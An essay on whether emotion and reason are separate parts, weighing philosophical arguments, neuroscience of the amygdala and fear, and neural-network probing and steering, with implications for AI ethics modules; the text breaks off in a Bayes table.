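# Are Emotion and Reason Separate Parts? The Evidence from Brains and AI Systems, and What It Means for Ethics Modules

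## What it would mean for emotion and reason to be separate parts

People have long distinguished emotion from reason. Plato divided the soul into a part that reasons, a part that desires and a spirited part prone to anger, and people still contrast the head with the heart. Psychologists and neuroscientists inherited the terms "emotion" and "reason". Some engineers have also adopted the division. They pair a component that plans with an ethics module, a separate component that judges or restrains the plans on moral grounds.

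The practical question behind such designs is whether someone could add feeling or morality to an agent that already reasons well, as a builder fits a smoke alarm in a finished house, and could also remove it without changing the reasoning. The answer depends on whether "emotion" and "reason" refer to parts at all. Health, for example, is real, and a person can lose it, but it is not a part of the body as the heart is.

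Affect covers states with a pleasant or unpleasant character and some level of arousal, such as emotions, moods and pains. An emotion is an episode, of fear or anger for example, that is usually about something (a dog, an insult) and usually brings bodily changes and a readiness to act. Deliberation means working out what to do by representing options and their consequences and comparing them. Valuation means assigning worth to options or outcomes so that an agent can choose between them. Suppose a woman with two job offers pictures the commute and salary that go with each, which is deliberation. She feels gloomy at the thought of one of the offices, which is affect. She then ranks one offer above the other, which is valuation. It is hard to classify the ranking as either emotion or reason, because both affect and deliberation contributed to it.

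### The visitor who asked for the University

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1949), in *Descartes' myth*, gave the classic example of someone looking for a part that does not exist. A foreigner visiting Oxford sees the colleges, libraries, playing fields and offices, then asks where the University is. His hosts have to explain that the University is the way everything he has seen is organized, not another building. Ryle called this error a category mistake, which means treating a term as if it named a thing of one logical type when it belongs to another.

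Another of Ryle's examples is closer to emotion. A newcomer to cricket learns what the bowlers, batsmen and fielders do, and complains that he cannot see whose job it is to supply the team spirit. Team spirit is roughly the keenness with which the players do their jobs, and, in Ryle's words, "performing a task keenly is not performing two tasks". If caring about other people is like team spirit in this way, nobody can give it to an agent by adding a separate part, just as adding a twelfth player would not supply team spirit. It could still be strengthened or ruined, as a captain can strengthen or ruin team spirit.

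Ryle aimed the argument at Descartes's division between mind and body, so applying it to emotion and reason is an analogy, and it proves less than it may seem to. The hosts can correct the visitor because they know how Oxford is organized. If he had asked for the Bodleian Library, they would have pointed to it. We can't tell whether "emotion" is more like the University or the Bodleian without examining brains and networks. Ryle said he was not denying that mental processes occur, and someone can likewise doubt that there is an emotion part without doubting that people have emotions. Philosophers also disagree about what is wrong with a category mistake, a question that takes up most of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes*.

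### Persons and their parts

In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (second edition, 2022), the neuroscientist Bennett and the philosopher Hacker go further, arguing that human beings, not their brains, think, reason and feel emotions. The section "Neuroscientists' confusions" in their emotion chapter lists Joseph LeDoux, Lisa Feldman Barrett and Antonio Damasio, three of the best-known living emotion researchers.

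Bennett and Hacker use the term "mereological fallacy" for ascribing to a part what makes sense only of the whole (mereology is the study of parts and wholes). Their *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle* (2006) points out that a clock keeps time but its fusee (a pulley inside the movement) does not, and that an aeroplane flies but its engines do not. They trace the point to Aristotle, who remarked that to call the soul angry is like saying that the soul weaves or builds. The amygdala is a small structure deep in the temporal lobe, and on this view the sentence "her amygdala was frightened" is senseless, so no experiment could show it to be true or false.

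The philosopher Daniel Dennett, one of their main targets, had defended such talk since 1969. Drayson's *The personal/subpersonal distinction* describes his two defenses. The first starts from how psychologists explain a capacity such as seeing depth. They break it into smaller capacities and assign each to a subsystem, and Dennett held that this works because the subsystems behave enough like people for the same words to fit. The second answers the objection that if a little man inside the head explains what a person does, a still smaller man is needed to explain him, and so on without end. Dennett replied that this regress arises only if the inner agents are as clever as the outer one. If each level consists of simpler agents than the level above, the analysis ends in operations so simple that nobody needs mental words to describe them. In his later exchange with the two critics, he added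 that a part of the brain can "sort of believe" something, as a small child sort of believes that her father is a doctor.

Bennett and Hacker are not persuaded. They argue that a piece of cortex meets none of the tests for believing, even in a weak sense, because it can't act as the child does when she points to her father's office after someone asks where the doctor is, or goes to the sofa to look for the cat. They grant, however, that words can take on new senses. *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism* (Balderas Rosas, 2014) lists the four ways to avoid their objection that they leave open: using a word in a derivative sense, extending its ordinary use, using a homonym, and using a metaphor.

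Nearly all of the two-part question survives Bennett and Hacker's objection if it is worded carefully. They say outright that finding the neural conditions that make feeling and thinking possible is neuroscience's job. We can therefore ask whether the structures a person needs in order to feel are distinct from those she needs in order to deliberate, without ascribing feelings to any structure. Their objection does rule out inferring an answer from a label, such as the word "conscience" that an engineer writes on a box in a diagram. They also regard mental descriptions of computers as mistaken, but for a different reason, since a computer is not a part of an animal.

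### Three kinds of separation

People who say that emotion and reason are separate may mean one of three things. Functional separation means that one can describe the two jobs separately, whatever carries them out. Mechanistic separation means that different parts do the two jobs and interact only weakly. Interventional separation means that someone can change one process without changing the other. Arguments about emotion often infer one kind of separation from another, and simple cases show that this inference is unreliable.

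Adding and subtracting are different functions, but most computer processors do both with largely the same circuit. To subtract, the processor flips the bits of the second number, adds one, and sends the result through the adder. Kidneys are the reverse case. The two organs do the same job, but they are separate enough that a surgeon can remove one and leave the other working.

Interventional separation can also occur without separate parts, a less familiar case that matters a good deal for neural networks. Suppose a system has two units with activities 3 and 1. One downstream process reads their sum, 4, and another reads their difference, 2. Both units serve both processes, so destroying the first unit damages both, reducing the sum to 1 and the difference to −1. But adding 1 to each unit's activity raises the sum to 6 and leaves the difference at 2. Someone could fairly object that the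 real parts of the system are the sum and the difference, not the units. Any claim of mechanistic separation therefore has to specify what counts as a part.

Limited tools can also make separate parts look inseparable. Two brain regions may do different work and exchange few signals but get their blood from the same artery. A clot in that artery disables both, so a doctor who could study only such strokes could never see one region fail without the other.

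### The case for two jobs

The psychologists Piotr Winkielman, Michael Inzlicht and Eddie Harmon-Jones defend the functional claim. They find it useful to reserve the word "cognition" for processes that represent and judge. These processes turn one representation into another and are meant to preserve truth, as when someone infers from a timetable that the last train has gone. On their own, they would not make that person mind that it had gone. The psychologists reserve "affect", "emotion" and "motivation" for processes that make an organism care about something and act on it, and that produce the bodily states it needs to do so.

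They support the distinction with cases in which feelings don't follow reasons. People are afraid at heights they know to be safe, and they like a stimulus more after mere repetition, although repetition gives them no reason to. Yet other examples they give show how closely the two jobs can work together. Cognitive control, the ability to hold back a habitual response in favor of a goal, seems like pure reasoning, but they cite evidence that it often starts with a slight negative feeling when goals conflict and weakens when experimenters remove that feeling. They were answering the neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa, who holds that emotion and cognition are thoroughly integrated in the brain, and they largely agreed with him about the brain's wiring. They argue that emotion and cognition are two different jobs, but leave open how many mechanisms do them.

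David Hume had drawn much the same line in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He held that reason discovers truths about how ideas relate to one another and what causes what. These discoveries move a person to act only if they bear on something the person already wants or dreads. For example, learning that a bridge is out changes a traveler's route only if the traveler wants to cross the river. This is why Hume called reason the slave of the passions. He added that a passion does not represent anything, so it cannot be true or false in the way a belief can.

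Hume distinguished reason from emotion by their roles, which does not require them to be separate organs. Critics have challenged this division most strongly on moral judgment. Someone who concludes that she must keep a promise seems both to state something that could be correct or incorrect and to be moved by it. If a single mental state can do both, the division is less clean than Hume thought, though it might still hold for most of mental life.

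### Weak coupling, with numbers

Parts in a brain or a network almost always affect one another to some degree, so mechanistic separation cannot mean total isolation. Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) provides a more suitable standard, near-decomposability. *Complex systems* (2011) summarizes the idea this way: a system is decomposable if its behavior is the sum of the independent behaviors of its parts, and nearly decomposable if the parts affect one another but the effects are small relative to the overall workings of the system.

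An example with four numbers shows this. Block A contains 100 and 60, and block B contains 40 and 0. At every step, each number moves 40% of the way toward the other number in its block and 1% of the way toward each number in the other block. After three steps, block A contains 76.7 and 76.4, and block B contains 23.6 and 23.3. The difference within each block has nearly disappeared, but the gap between the block averages has narrowed only from 60 to 53 and takes about 17 steps to halve.

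Someone who studied only block A would have predicted values close to 80 over those three steps, an error of less than 5%. This illustrates Simon's finding that, in the short run, each block behaves nearly as if the other were absent. Over the long run, block B affects block A only through B's average. At each step, A's average moves 2% of the way toward B's average, regardless of how B's total is divided between its two members.

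If we raise the 1% to 20%, the four numbers after one step are 52 and 60 in block A and 40 and 48 in block B. The gap between the averages has dropped from 60 to 12, and it shrinks as quickly as the differences inside the blocks. We can still group the numbers into blocks, but the grouping no longer helps us predict anything. The blocks don't suddenly merge at any point between 1% and 20%, so mechanistic separation is a matter of degree. It also depends on the timescale, since two systems may run independently for a second but strongly affect each other over an hour.

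### What damage can reveal

For most of the field's history, researchers could not measure such couplings in a human brain, so they relied on the effects of brain damage. They most valued evidence of a double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs task A but not task B, and damage to another part impairs B but not A.

A one-way result is weak evidence for separate parts because one task may simply be harder. Suppose both tasks draw on a single pool of brain capacity, and that task A needs 80% of it and task B needs 50%. A patient left with 60% will fail at A and manage B. But no loss from that pool could produce a patient who manages A and fails at B. Finding such a patient as well would rule out the single-pool explanation, but it would not by itself show that each task has its own module.

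*Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) showed why that conclusion does not follow. Neurologists had described patients who read concrete words such as "chair" much better than abstract words such as "truth", and at least one patient with the opposite pattern. Plaut trained an artificial neural network to map the spellings of both kinds of words to their meanings. According to *Commentary on Thomas*, the network had feed-forward connections, which carry signals from input toward output, and recurrent connections, which feed activity back so that the network can improve on a rough first answer. The concrete words had more features of meaning, so they benefited more from the recurrent connections and depended less on the feed-forward ones. The network did relatively worse on abstract words when Plaut damaged the feed-forward connections, and on concrete words when he damaged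 the recurrent ones.

That is a double dissociation, yet the network had no separate modules for abstract and concrete words. Every word used both sets of connections. The damage showed that the two sets worked differently, but it could not show what each set was for. The results of individual lesions were even less clear, because random damage to either set could sometimes produce either deficit.

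Chance can also produce double dissociations, with even less structure. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, built a network with a single route and a single mechanism and still found apparent double dissociations. They argue that the performance of damaged networks follows a bell curve, so a few cases at the tails will look strikingly lopsided in one direction or the other. Neurologists make the problem worse because they tend to write up the striking patients.

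Evidence from patients still has value. The cognitive scientist Nick Chater concludes that double dissociation cannot serve as a general principle for uncovering the mind's structure, and that each inference from a deficit to that structure has to be judged on its own merits, alongside other experiments and models. That seems right. Suppose one patient loses her fear but still plans well, while another plans badly but is as fearful as ever. Their brains differ in some way that matters for fear and planning, but it would take further evidence to show that the difference lies in an emotion part and a reason part.

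### Reading and changing an artificial network

Researchers can record every unit in an artificial network and alter any of them, which neurologists cannot do with a brain. A network consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes the total through a simple function. Training sets the weights. The units' values for a given input are called activations. In a language model, which is a network that produces text, the activations at one layer for one word or piece of a word form a list of thousands of numbers. Such a list is called a vector and can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each number.

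A probe is a small formula for estimating some property from a model's activations. To build one for fear, a researcher might record the activations while a model processes a thousand frightening passages and a thousand calm ones, then fit a set of weights *w* so that the score *w · h* (each activation in the list *h* multiplied by its weight, then added up) is high for the frightening passages and low for the calm ones. If the probe also works on new passages, the information is present in the network, but this doesn't show that the network uses it.

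Steering tests whether a network uses a direction. The researcher picks a direction *v* in the space of activations, replaces *h* with *h + αv* while the network is running, where *α* sets the strength, and watches how the network's behavior changes. Adding 1 to both units in the two-unit example was steering along the direction (1, 1), and it changed the sum but not the difference. In a real network, a change in the expected behavior shows that the direction has causal influence. To claim interventional separation, the researcher must also check that other abilities stayed the same. A large *α* will usually disturb many things at once.

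The remaining terms come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. Reward is a number that the training procedure assigns to what the agent does, and nothing about the number implies that the agent enjoys it. A policy is the rule that takes the agent from a situation to an action, or to a probability for each possible action. A value function estimates how much reward the agent can expect from a situation onward, usually counting later rewards for less:

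V(s) = expected value of (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps after r₁ counts as 0.9 × 0.9 × 10, or 8.1.

The engineering gives little support for treating reward and value as the agent's feelings and the policy as its reason. Some programs keep the value function and the policy in separate networks, some let them share most of their layers, and some learn a policy with no value function. With language models, developers usually compute the reward outside the model, often with a second network, and discard both that network and any value function once training ends. They deploy only the policy, and whatever it learned from the rewards is spread somewhere among its weights.

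## The threat circuit and the idea of an emotional brain

If emotion has its own part of the brain, the best candidate is a ring of structures around the top of the brainstem, the best known of which is the amygdala. Seizures that begin in this region can fill a person with terror or ecstasy, and people who have lost the amygdala can know that something is dangerous yet show no fear of it. Neuroscientists have also traced how a sound that predicts pain triggers a bodily reaction through the amygdala.

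### Three brains in one

The neuroscientist Paul MacLean, in *Evolution of the Psychencephalon* (1982), described the human forebrain as three brains in one, a "triune brain". The innermost, which he traced to reptiles, handles daily routines and displays such as courtship and threat. Around it lies the limbic system, which he named in 1952, traced to early mammals and connected with emotion. The neocortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, expanded last and in humans supplies language. *The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune* (2022) quotes him likening the three to "interconnected biological computers", each with its own intelligence, subjectivity and memory. Barrett, in *Triune brain myth*, sums up the idea as a core for appetites inside a layer for emotion, with a rational cortex controlling them. This division resembles Plato's three-part soul.

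MacLean had experiments to support his idea. In the green anolis lizard, nearly all the fibers from each eye cross to the opposite half of the brain. He damaged the "reptilian" core on one side and then covered one eye at a time. A lizard using only the eye that fed the damaged side could still climb and catch crickets, but it ignored a rival male. It gave the full challenge display when it used the other eye. He also raised hamsters without a neocortex, and they played, mated and reared their young. When he removed part of the limbic cortex as well, the hamsters did not play and the females were poorer mothers.

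His best evidence about emotion came from people with epilepsy. Seizures in the limbic part of the temporal lobe often begin with a vivid feeling, and the abnormal activity tends to stay inside the limbic system. This is roughly what we would expect if the limbic system met Simon's standard of near-decomposability, with its structures affecting one another strongly and the rest of the brain weakly.

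MacLean reported that the same seizures can also bring a sense of discovery, or a free-floating conviction that something is real, true and important. Such a conviction sounds more like part of reasoning, so the label "emotional" doesn't fit these seizures very well. He also linked foresight and concern for other people to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the newest layer, and argued that this region is unusual in receiving signals from the internal organs. His own account therefore put much of what we call conscience outside the emotional layer.

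Biologists reject the layers themselves. "Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside" (2020), by Joseph Cesario, David Johnson and Heather Eisthen, argues that species do not form a ladder from lizard to rat to human, with each step adding a layer. Lizards and mammals share a common ancestor and have been evolving separately for the same length of time, and all vertebrates have the same basic brain regions. *Art therapy and neuroscience* (2024) explains that reptiles have counterparts of the structures that the theory credits to mammals, but in different sizes and proportions. The layered model was still familiar enough in 2020 for Salon's *No, you don't have a "lizard brain"* to call it "the Psychology 101 model of the brain". Cesario and his colleagues found errors of this kind in 12 of the 14 introductory psychology textbooks they checked that discussed brain evolution.

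The supposedly old parts of the brain also kept changing. The amygdala has more than a dozen subregions. Three of them are far more developed in monkeys than in rats, and these connect strongly with areas of cortex that are also more developed in monkeys. In *Précis on The Cognitive-Emotional Brain* (2015, published with replies), Pessoa takes this as a sign that the amygdala and cortex evolved together, rather than cortex being added to an unchanged amygdala.

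The limbic system may still be a real anatomical grouping. According to *Dual computational systems in the development and evolution of mammalian brains* (2026), its parts develop from a common embryonic source that is distinct from the neocortex's. But a shared origin doesn't give them a single job. They include structures for smell as well as the hippocampus, which is central to memory and navigation. Grouping by embryonic origin also puts the cingulate cortex, which MacLean counted as limbic, with the neocortex. Researchers still haven't agreed on which parts belong to the system, let alone on what the whole of it does.

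### From a tone to a frozen rat

Joseph LeDoux's work on the amygdala gives a much more precise case for a separate mechanism, because it follows one reaction from beginning to end. A rat hears a tone and then gets a mild shock to its feet. After a few pairings, the tone alone makes the rat freeze and raises its blood pressure. This is conditioning, in which an animal learns to react to a harmless signal because something unpleasant has followed it.

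The signal from the ear travels through the brainstem to the auditory part of the thalamus, a relay station in the middle of the brain, where the route divides. One branch runs directly to the lateral nucleus of the amygdala, and the other goes to the auditory cortex first. Rats whose auditory cortex LeDoux had destroyed still learned to fear a simple tone, but rats without the auditory thalamus did not. In *The Emotional Brain* (1996), he put the direct trip, which he called the low road, at about 12 milliseconds, and the trip through the cortex, the high road, at nearly twice that. On this account, a hiker who jumps back from a curved stick before seeing that it isn't a snake is reacting to the low road's signal while the cortex is still processing the image.

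Signals about the tone and the shock meet in the lateral nucleus, where the pairing strengthens the connections that carry signals about the tone. The lateral nucleus activates the central nucleus, which sends signals to regions that control the body's responses. In 1988 LeDoux and his colleagues damaged two of those regions in different rats. Rats with damage to the lateral hypothalamus still froze, but their blood pressure no longer rose. Damage to the central gray, a region of the midbrain, stopped the freezing but left the rise in blood pressure intact.

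This is detailed evidence for mechanistic separation, but it also complicates the idea of a single emotion part. The 1988 experiment found a double dissociation between two components of fear, which most people would call one emotion, so counting parts by dissociation would divide fear itself into several.

### Losing the reaction or losing the facts

Antoine Bechara and colleagues (1995) studied the question in people, and their results seem to separate feeling from knowing. One patient, S.M., had lost the amygdala on both sides of her brain to Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare genetic disorder, but her hippocampus was intact. A second patient had lost the hippocampus on both sides but still had the amygdala. A third had lost both structures.

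The researchers showed them colored slides and sounded a loud horn after one of the colors. They measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly. Healthy volunteers soon began to sweat at the color that came before the horn, and afterwards they could say which color it was. S.M. could also say which color it was, but she never began to sweat at it. The patient without a hippocampus sweated normally at the color but could not say which one it was. The patient with both kinds of damage neither sweated at the color nor remembered it. A test with tones instead of colors gave the same pattern.

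S.M. did sweat at the horn itself, so her sweat glands and the nerves that control them still worked. She had lost the ability to learn a new bodily reaction. Three patients is a very small sample, and Plaut's network showed that a double dissociation doesn't reveal what each damaged part was for. But animal studies had already traced the amygdala's route to the body, which makes the anatomical interpretation much more credible than it would be from the patients alone.

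The study separates learning to react to a signal from learning which signal came before the horn. It would still be a stretch to call this a separation of emotion from reason. The patient without a hippocampus could no longer form new memories for facts and events, but memory is different from deliberation, and the patient might have compared two written job offers perfectly well. Sweating is also different from the feeling of fear.

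### Panic without an amygdala

Many people came to call the amygdala the brain's fear center, and S.M.'s behavior seemed to confirm it. In a 2011 study by Justin Feinstein and colleagues, she walked through a haunted house without fear and handled a snake in a pet shop with evident curiosity, although she had said she hated snakes.

Feinstein and colleagues (2013) then had S.M. and two other patients, identical twins with the same disease, take a breath of air containing 35% carbon dioxide, which briefly makes people feel that they are suffocating. Experiments on mice had suggested that the amygdala itself detects the gas, so the researchers expected the patients to stay calm. All three panicked, compared with only 3 of 12 healthy volunteers. S.M. waved her hand at the mask and called for help, and she described the feeling as new.

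So people can feel intense fear without an amygdala. The researchers suggest that S.M. would have needed an amygdala to connect a snake or a stranger with fear, while the gas acts on other brain structures through sensors inside the body. The patients also showed less anticipation than the volunteers who panicked, whose hearts sped up and who began to sweat before inhaling. Panic could easily survive the loss of a circuit that learns about dangers in the outside world and prepares the body for them, but it should not survive the loss of a center that produces all fear.

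LeDoux came to think that the phrase "fear circuit" had misled people, partly through his own earlier use of it. In 2016, he and the psychiatrist Daniel Pine proposed a framework with two systems. Defensive circuits, including the amygdala, detect threats and produce responses such as freezing and a racing heart, and they can do this without any feeling. Conscious fear depends on other circuits, mostly in the cortex, which also support attention and working memory, the ability to hold information in mind for a few seconds. The defensive circuits influence the feeling by changing the body and the brain's state of arousal, but the feeling doesn't arise in them.

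LeDoux and Pine had a medical reason for the change. Drug developers often test potential anxiety treatments by checking whether they make rats less timid. If timid behavior and anxious feelings come from different circuits, a drug that passes this test might make a patient more willing to go to a party but leave her just as miserable there. They thought this could explain why the search for new anxiety drugs had gone so badly.

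Michael Fanselow and Zachary Pennington, who also study fear in rodents, objected that the evidence doesn't require two systems. Feelings and defensive reactions might have one cause and still sometimes fail to match, since reports of feelings are noisy and each reaction has its own control further downstream. They also worried that the framework would lead researchers to rely on introspection again, which they consider a poor basis for a science of treatment. That is a fair objection to the medical argument, and the dispute remains open. But the two-system framework gives little support to the idea of a separate emotion part, because it puts the feeling of fear in the same system as thinking.

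### Attention, value and the "cognitive" cortex

Pessoa challenges the idea of an emotional brain in a different way, by showing how much else its supposed parts do. The amygdala helps select what a person attends to and helps assign value, including positive value. People with amygdala damage do badly on a gambling task. Rats with such damage can become more impulsive when choosing between a small reward now and a larger one later, a choice that is a standard example of what reason is for.

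Pessoa also doubts that human vision has a special low road to the amygdala. The proposed route bypasses the cortex, running from the eye through the superior colliculus, in the midbrain, and the pulvinar, in the thalamus. It is supposed to make emotional vision fast, automatic and unconscious. Pessoa replies that people do not process emotional images markedly faster than other images. They use fine detail as well as the coarse outlines that such a route would carry, and they can detect emotional content quickly and unconsciously without an amygdala. With Ralph Adolphs, he proposed that visual information reaches the amygdala in "multiple waves" over many routes, most of them involving the cortex. This does not challenge LeDoux's direct auditory route in rats, but it removes much of the reason for thinking that people have a separate fast system for emotion.

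Scans of the prefrontal cortex gave researchers another argument that emotion and reason are separate. Activity in its upper and outer areas rose during demanding mental tasks and fell during emotional ones, while activity in its lower areas and the amygdala did the reverse. It looked as if emotion and cognition suppressed each other. In one study, people held images in memory while looking at upsetting pictures. The pictures reduced activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area that supports working memory, and made people worse at remembering the images.

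Other experiments don't fit this seesaw pattern. Dean Mobbs and colleagues (2010) had each participant in a scanner put one foot in a box while watching a recorded video, which seemed live, of a tarantula in one of the box's compartments. As the spider came closer, activity rose in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, part of the supposedly cognitive upper region. A large analysis by Alexander Shackman and colleagues in 2011 found that negative emotion, pain and cognitive control activate overlapping areas there. In another study, activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex rose both when people saw emotional pictures and when they had more to remember.

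Pessoa's explanation is that emotion needs some of the same limited resources as other tasks. Suppose someone is solving a problem when the screen changes color to warn that a shock may come within the next 30 seconds. She has to remember the warning, switch between the problem and watching for a further signal, and hold back an answer if the shock is about to arrive. Updating memory, switching tasks and holding back responses are standard examples of cognition. If responding to the threat uses these resources, fewer are left for the problem, and brain activity related to the problem may fall even though emotion and cognition are not opposing systems.

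### How connected is too connected?

Pessoa's last argument is about the connections between brain regions. By one estimate from monkeys, the amygdala connects directly to about 40% of prefrontal areas and can reach about 90% with one more connection. He places the amygdala in at least three networks, for vision, control of the body and value. The anterior insula, a region that tracks the state of the body, is also among the most versatile in the brain. He calls such regions hubs and argues that a hub's function depends on which network it is interacting with at the time. He concludes that the brain "is not decomposable in terms of emotion (or motivation) and cognition".

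The wiring figures alone do not establish this. Simon's standard concerns how strongly parts affect each other, and a path of two connections may carry almost no influence. Pessoa also notes that highly connected regions occur all over the brain, so the amygdala's reach may not be unusual. His group found more direct evidence in brain scans of people who saw a cue offering money for a quick, correct answer. The money cue made the network harder to divide into separate communities than a cue that offered nothing, mostly because activity in the two communities they had found became more strongly correlated. Correlated activity can come from a shared input, so this doesn't prove that the communities were influencing each other. It does suggest that the boundary between them weakens when something is at stake, which is when a separate motivational part ought to be most active.

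Conti, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026) take the same view in *Emotion Beyond Bias*, concluding that even the amygdala doesn't behave as "a dedicated affect module". Their article is theoretical and selects its literature to build an argument, so it shows that the view is current but doesn't independently test it. They also mention recordings from single cells in the amygdala that show distinct groups of neurons for positive and negative value. This is slight evidence against their view, since the amygdala may contain smaller parts with specialized jobs even if the whole is a poor candidate for an emotion part.

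In a commentary on Pessoa's book, the neurologist Patrik Vuilleumier agreed that simple dichotomies had failed, but he found Pessoa's alternative so general that it was hard to see what could refute it. His main example was the concept of "resources." When a demanding task absorbs attention, emotional pictures can lose their effect on the visual and prefrontal cortex but still activate the amygdala. One could reply that the task must have left some resources over, but then the theory will fit any result unless someone can measure resources separately. The finding is also hard to explain unless the amygdala is less sensitive to attention than the other areas.

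He also defended a version of the low road. Some people blinded by damage to the visual cortex still react to emotional faces they say they cannot see, which seems to require a route outside the visual cortex. The route's role in healthy people was unresolved, and he expected any rapid unconscious processing to be crude and to work only for some stimuli, faces more than complex scenes. Constantino Méndez-Bértolo and colleagues (2016) later found a similar pattern using electrodes inside the human amygdala. The amygdala began to respond to fearful faces after 74 milliseconds, earlier than the visual areas they recorded from. The response depended on coarse visual information, and disturbing scenes did not produce it. Pessoa's doubts about a general fast road for emotion hold up reasonably well, but his doubts about any fast road now look too strong.

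Vuilleumier's warning about brain scans applies to both sides. A scan measures blood flow in small blocks of tissue, each containing a huge number of neurons, so emotion and memory could activate the same block through different cells. Neighboring parts of the amygdala differ greatly. Bos, Brummelman and Terburg, in another reply to Pessoa, cite people with damage confined to the basolateral part who became more vigilant for signs of fear, the opposite of what one might expect from S.M.'s case.

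Pessoa granted that the field needed more exact mechanisms and said he had offered a general framework for others to refine. He conceded more to Winkielman, Inzlicht and Harmon-Jones, who hold that caring about something and representing it are different jobs. He preferred not to separate the two but called their position "certainly defensible". He also thought it reasonable to call processes "emotional" if they are more directly linked to the body, provided that researchers remember how closely those processes work with others. His argument is about how the brain does these jobs, so people can still describe the jobs separately.

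### A feeling that a drug can cut short

Most of the evidence so far comes from brain damage, which is permanent and usually messy, or from scans, which are slow. In *Conserved brain-wide emergence of emotional response from sensory experience*, Kauvar, Richman and colleagues (2025) used a reversible intervention and recorded electrical activity across the brains of people and mice. They blew brief puffs of air at one eye. Each puff caused a quick reflex blink, then a slower, partial closing of the eye. People called the puffs unpleasant, and one said, "it made me jump!"

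The researchers then gave a dose of ketamine that leaves people awake but detached. The reflex blink remained, but the later closing of the eye shrank. People still noticed the puffs but largely stopped describing them as unpleasant. Mice showed the same two-part response, and ketamine had the same effect on it. General anesthesia abolished the blink as well.

The human recordings came from epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. In mice, the team recorded thousands of individual neurons. In both species, signals from the puff spread across most of the recorded brain within a fraction of a second, and a slower pattern of activity followed. Ketamine left the fast spread almost unchanged but shortened the slower pattern. The slower pattern extended over much of the brain rather than being confined to an emotional region, although it lasted longer in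 frontal and limbic areas than in many others.

In mice, the effect of the puffs also built up. After a series of eight, the mice kept their eyes partly closed for a while and sought rewards less. The researchers could reproduce ketamine's effect in a simple model by changing only the time that activity takes to fade. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose each puff adds 1 unit of activity, puffs come five seconds apart, and the activity decays with a time constant of 10 seconds (the time it takes to fall to 37%). About 61% of the activity is left when the next puff arrives, and the total just after the eighth puff is 2.5. If the time constant is 1 second, less than 1% is left each time, so the total after the eighth puff is only 1.0 and no lasting state develops.

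The human part of the study has an important weakness. Of the 14 implanted patients with comparable doses, the researchers analyzed the brain activity of 7, whom they selected because ketamine had reduced their late eye closing and the closing had later recovered. They had a reason to select, since some of the other patients were taking epilepsy drugs that may block ketamine's effects, but the result describes only people in whom the drug had worked. Few electrodes were in the amygdala, so it may contribute more than the recordings suggest. The main finding is more believable because it agrees with the results in mice than it would be from seven patients alone.

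Ketamine separated a lasting unpleasant state from a reflex and from awareness of the puff. This is interventional separation without a separate emotional region, much as adding 1 to both units in the earlier two-unit example changed their sum but left their difference unchanged. It doesn't show that emotion is separate from reason, because nobody asked the participants to plan anything during the puffs, and their planning might well have suffered. Ketamine also shortened the response of mouse brains to a neutral tone, and it blocks receptors that help sustain activity in working memory, which deliberation needs. The drug seems to affect how long brain activity lasts, whether or not the activity is emotional.

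Functional separation holds up best of the three kinds, since even Pessoa allows it. Interventional separation holds for narrower pairs of processes, such as a learned sweating response and knowledge of which color came before the horn. Mechanistic separation also holds on this smaller scale. The pathway that makes a rat freeze when it hears a tone is a mechanism with parts that researchers can damage one at a time, but it makes up only a fraction of fear, and fear is one emotion among many. Nobody has found a comparable boundary between emotion as a whole and reason.

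## How the brain may construct emotions from general processes

One explanation for the missing boundary is that the brain has no mechanisms used only for emotion. Lisa Feldman Barrett has developed this idea into the theory of constructed emotion. Most psychologists think the brain assembles a memory afresh each time from more basic processes, instead of replaying a recording. Barrett and Lida (2024), in *Constructionist Approaches to Emotion in Psychology and Related Fields*, propose that the brain assembles an episode of fear or joy in much the same way, using processes that also produce memories, perceptions and actions.

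### Predicting the body

The theory starts with how the brain keeps the body supplied with what it needs. When a woman stands up, gravity pulls blood toward her legs. She might faint if her brain responded only after her blood pressure had dropped, so it begins adjusting her heart and blood vessels as she rises. Physiologists call this advance regulation allostasis, and Barrett regards it as the brain's main task.

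Allostasis depends on interoception, the brain's sensing and prediction of the state of the body. The brain predicts signals from the heart, lungs and gut, then compares them with the signals that arrive. Any difference is a prediction error. The brain can remove the error by revising its prediction or by changing the body until it matches the prediction. In *Active interoceptive inference and the emotional brain*, Seth and Friston (2016) explain that the brain changes the body through the reflexes that control the organs, using its predictions as their targets. Suppose a man's heart is beating 70 times a minute as he reaches a staircase, and his brain predicts 110. The reflexes speed up his heart to match. If it reaches 130 instead, the extra 20 beats a minute are a prediction error that his brain still has to account for.

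The brain explains sensory signals by categorizing them, using concepts learned from experience. A category here is any group of things that someone treats as alike for some purpose. Barrett and Lida give the example of a dandelion, which is food in a salad, a weed in a garden and a flower in a bouquet. Signals from the body can also be categorized in different ways. Lindquist, Wager and colleagues (2012) note in *The brain basis of emotion* that a person may experience a racing heart as a physical symptom, a feeling of being wound up, or fear.

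On this theory, episodes of anger have little in common physically. One person shouts at a driver and another weeps over a betrayal, and the word "anger" helps a child learn to group the two. The evidence that words help is mixed, though. Van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger (2023), in *Basic Emotions or Constructed Emotions*, describe an experiment in which American adults learned three emotion categories that have names in other languages but not in English. Giving them the names did not help them learn the categories.

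### One racing heart, two conclusions

Bayes' rule gives a simple picture of the last step. Before the signal arrives, each category has a prior, which is how probable it is in that situation. Each also has a likelihood, which is how probable the signal would be if that category were correct. Multiplying the two and dividing by the total for all the categories gives the posterior, the probability of the category now that the signal has arrived:

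P(category | signal) = P(signal | category) × P(category) ÷ total

Here are invented numbers for a student who notices her heart racing, first while waiting for an exam and later while climbing the stairs.

| Category | Prior before the exam | Prior on the stairs | Likelihood of a racing heart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 30% | 1% | 60% |
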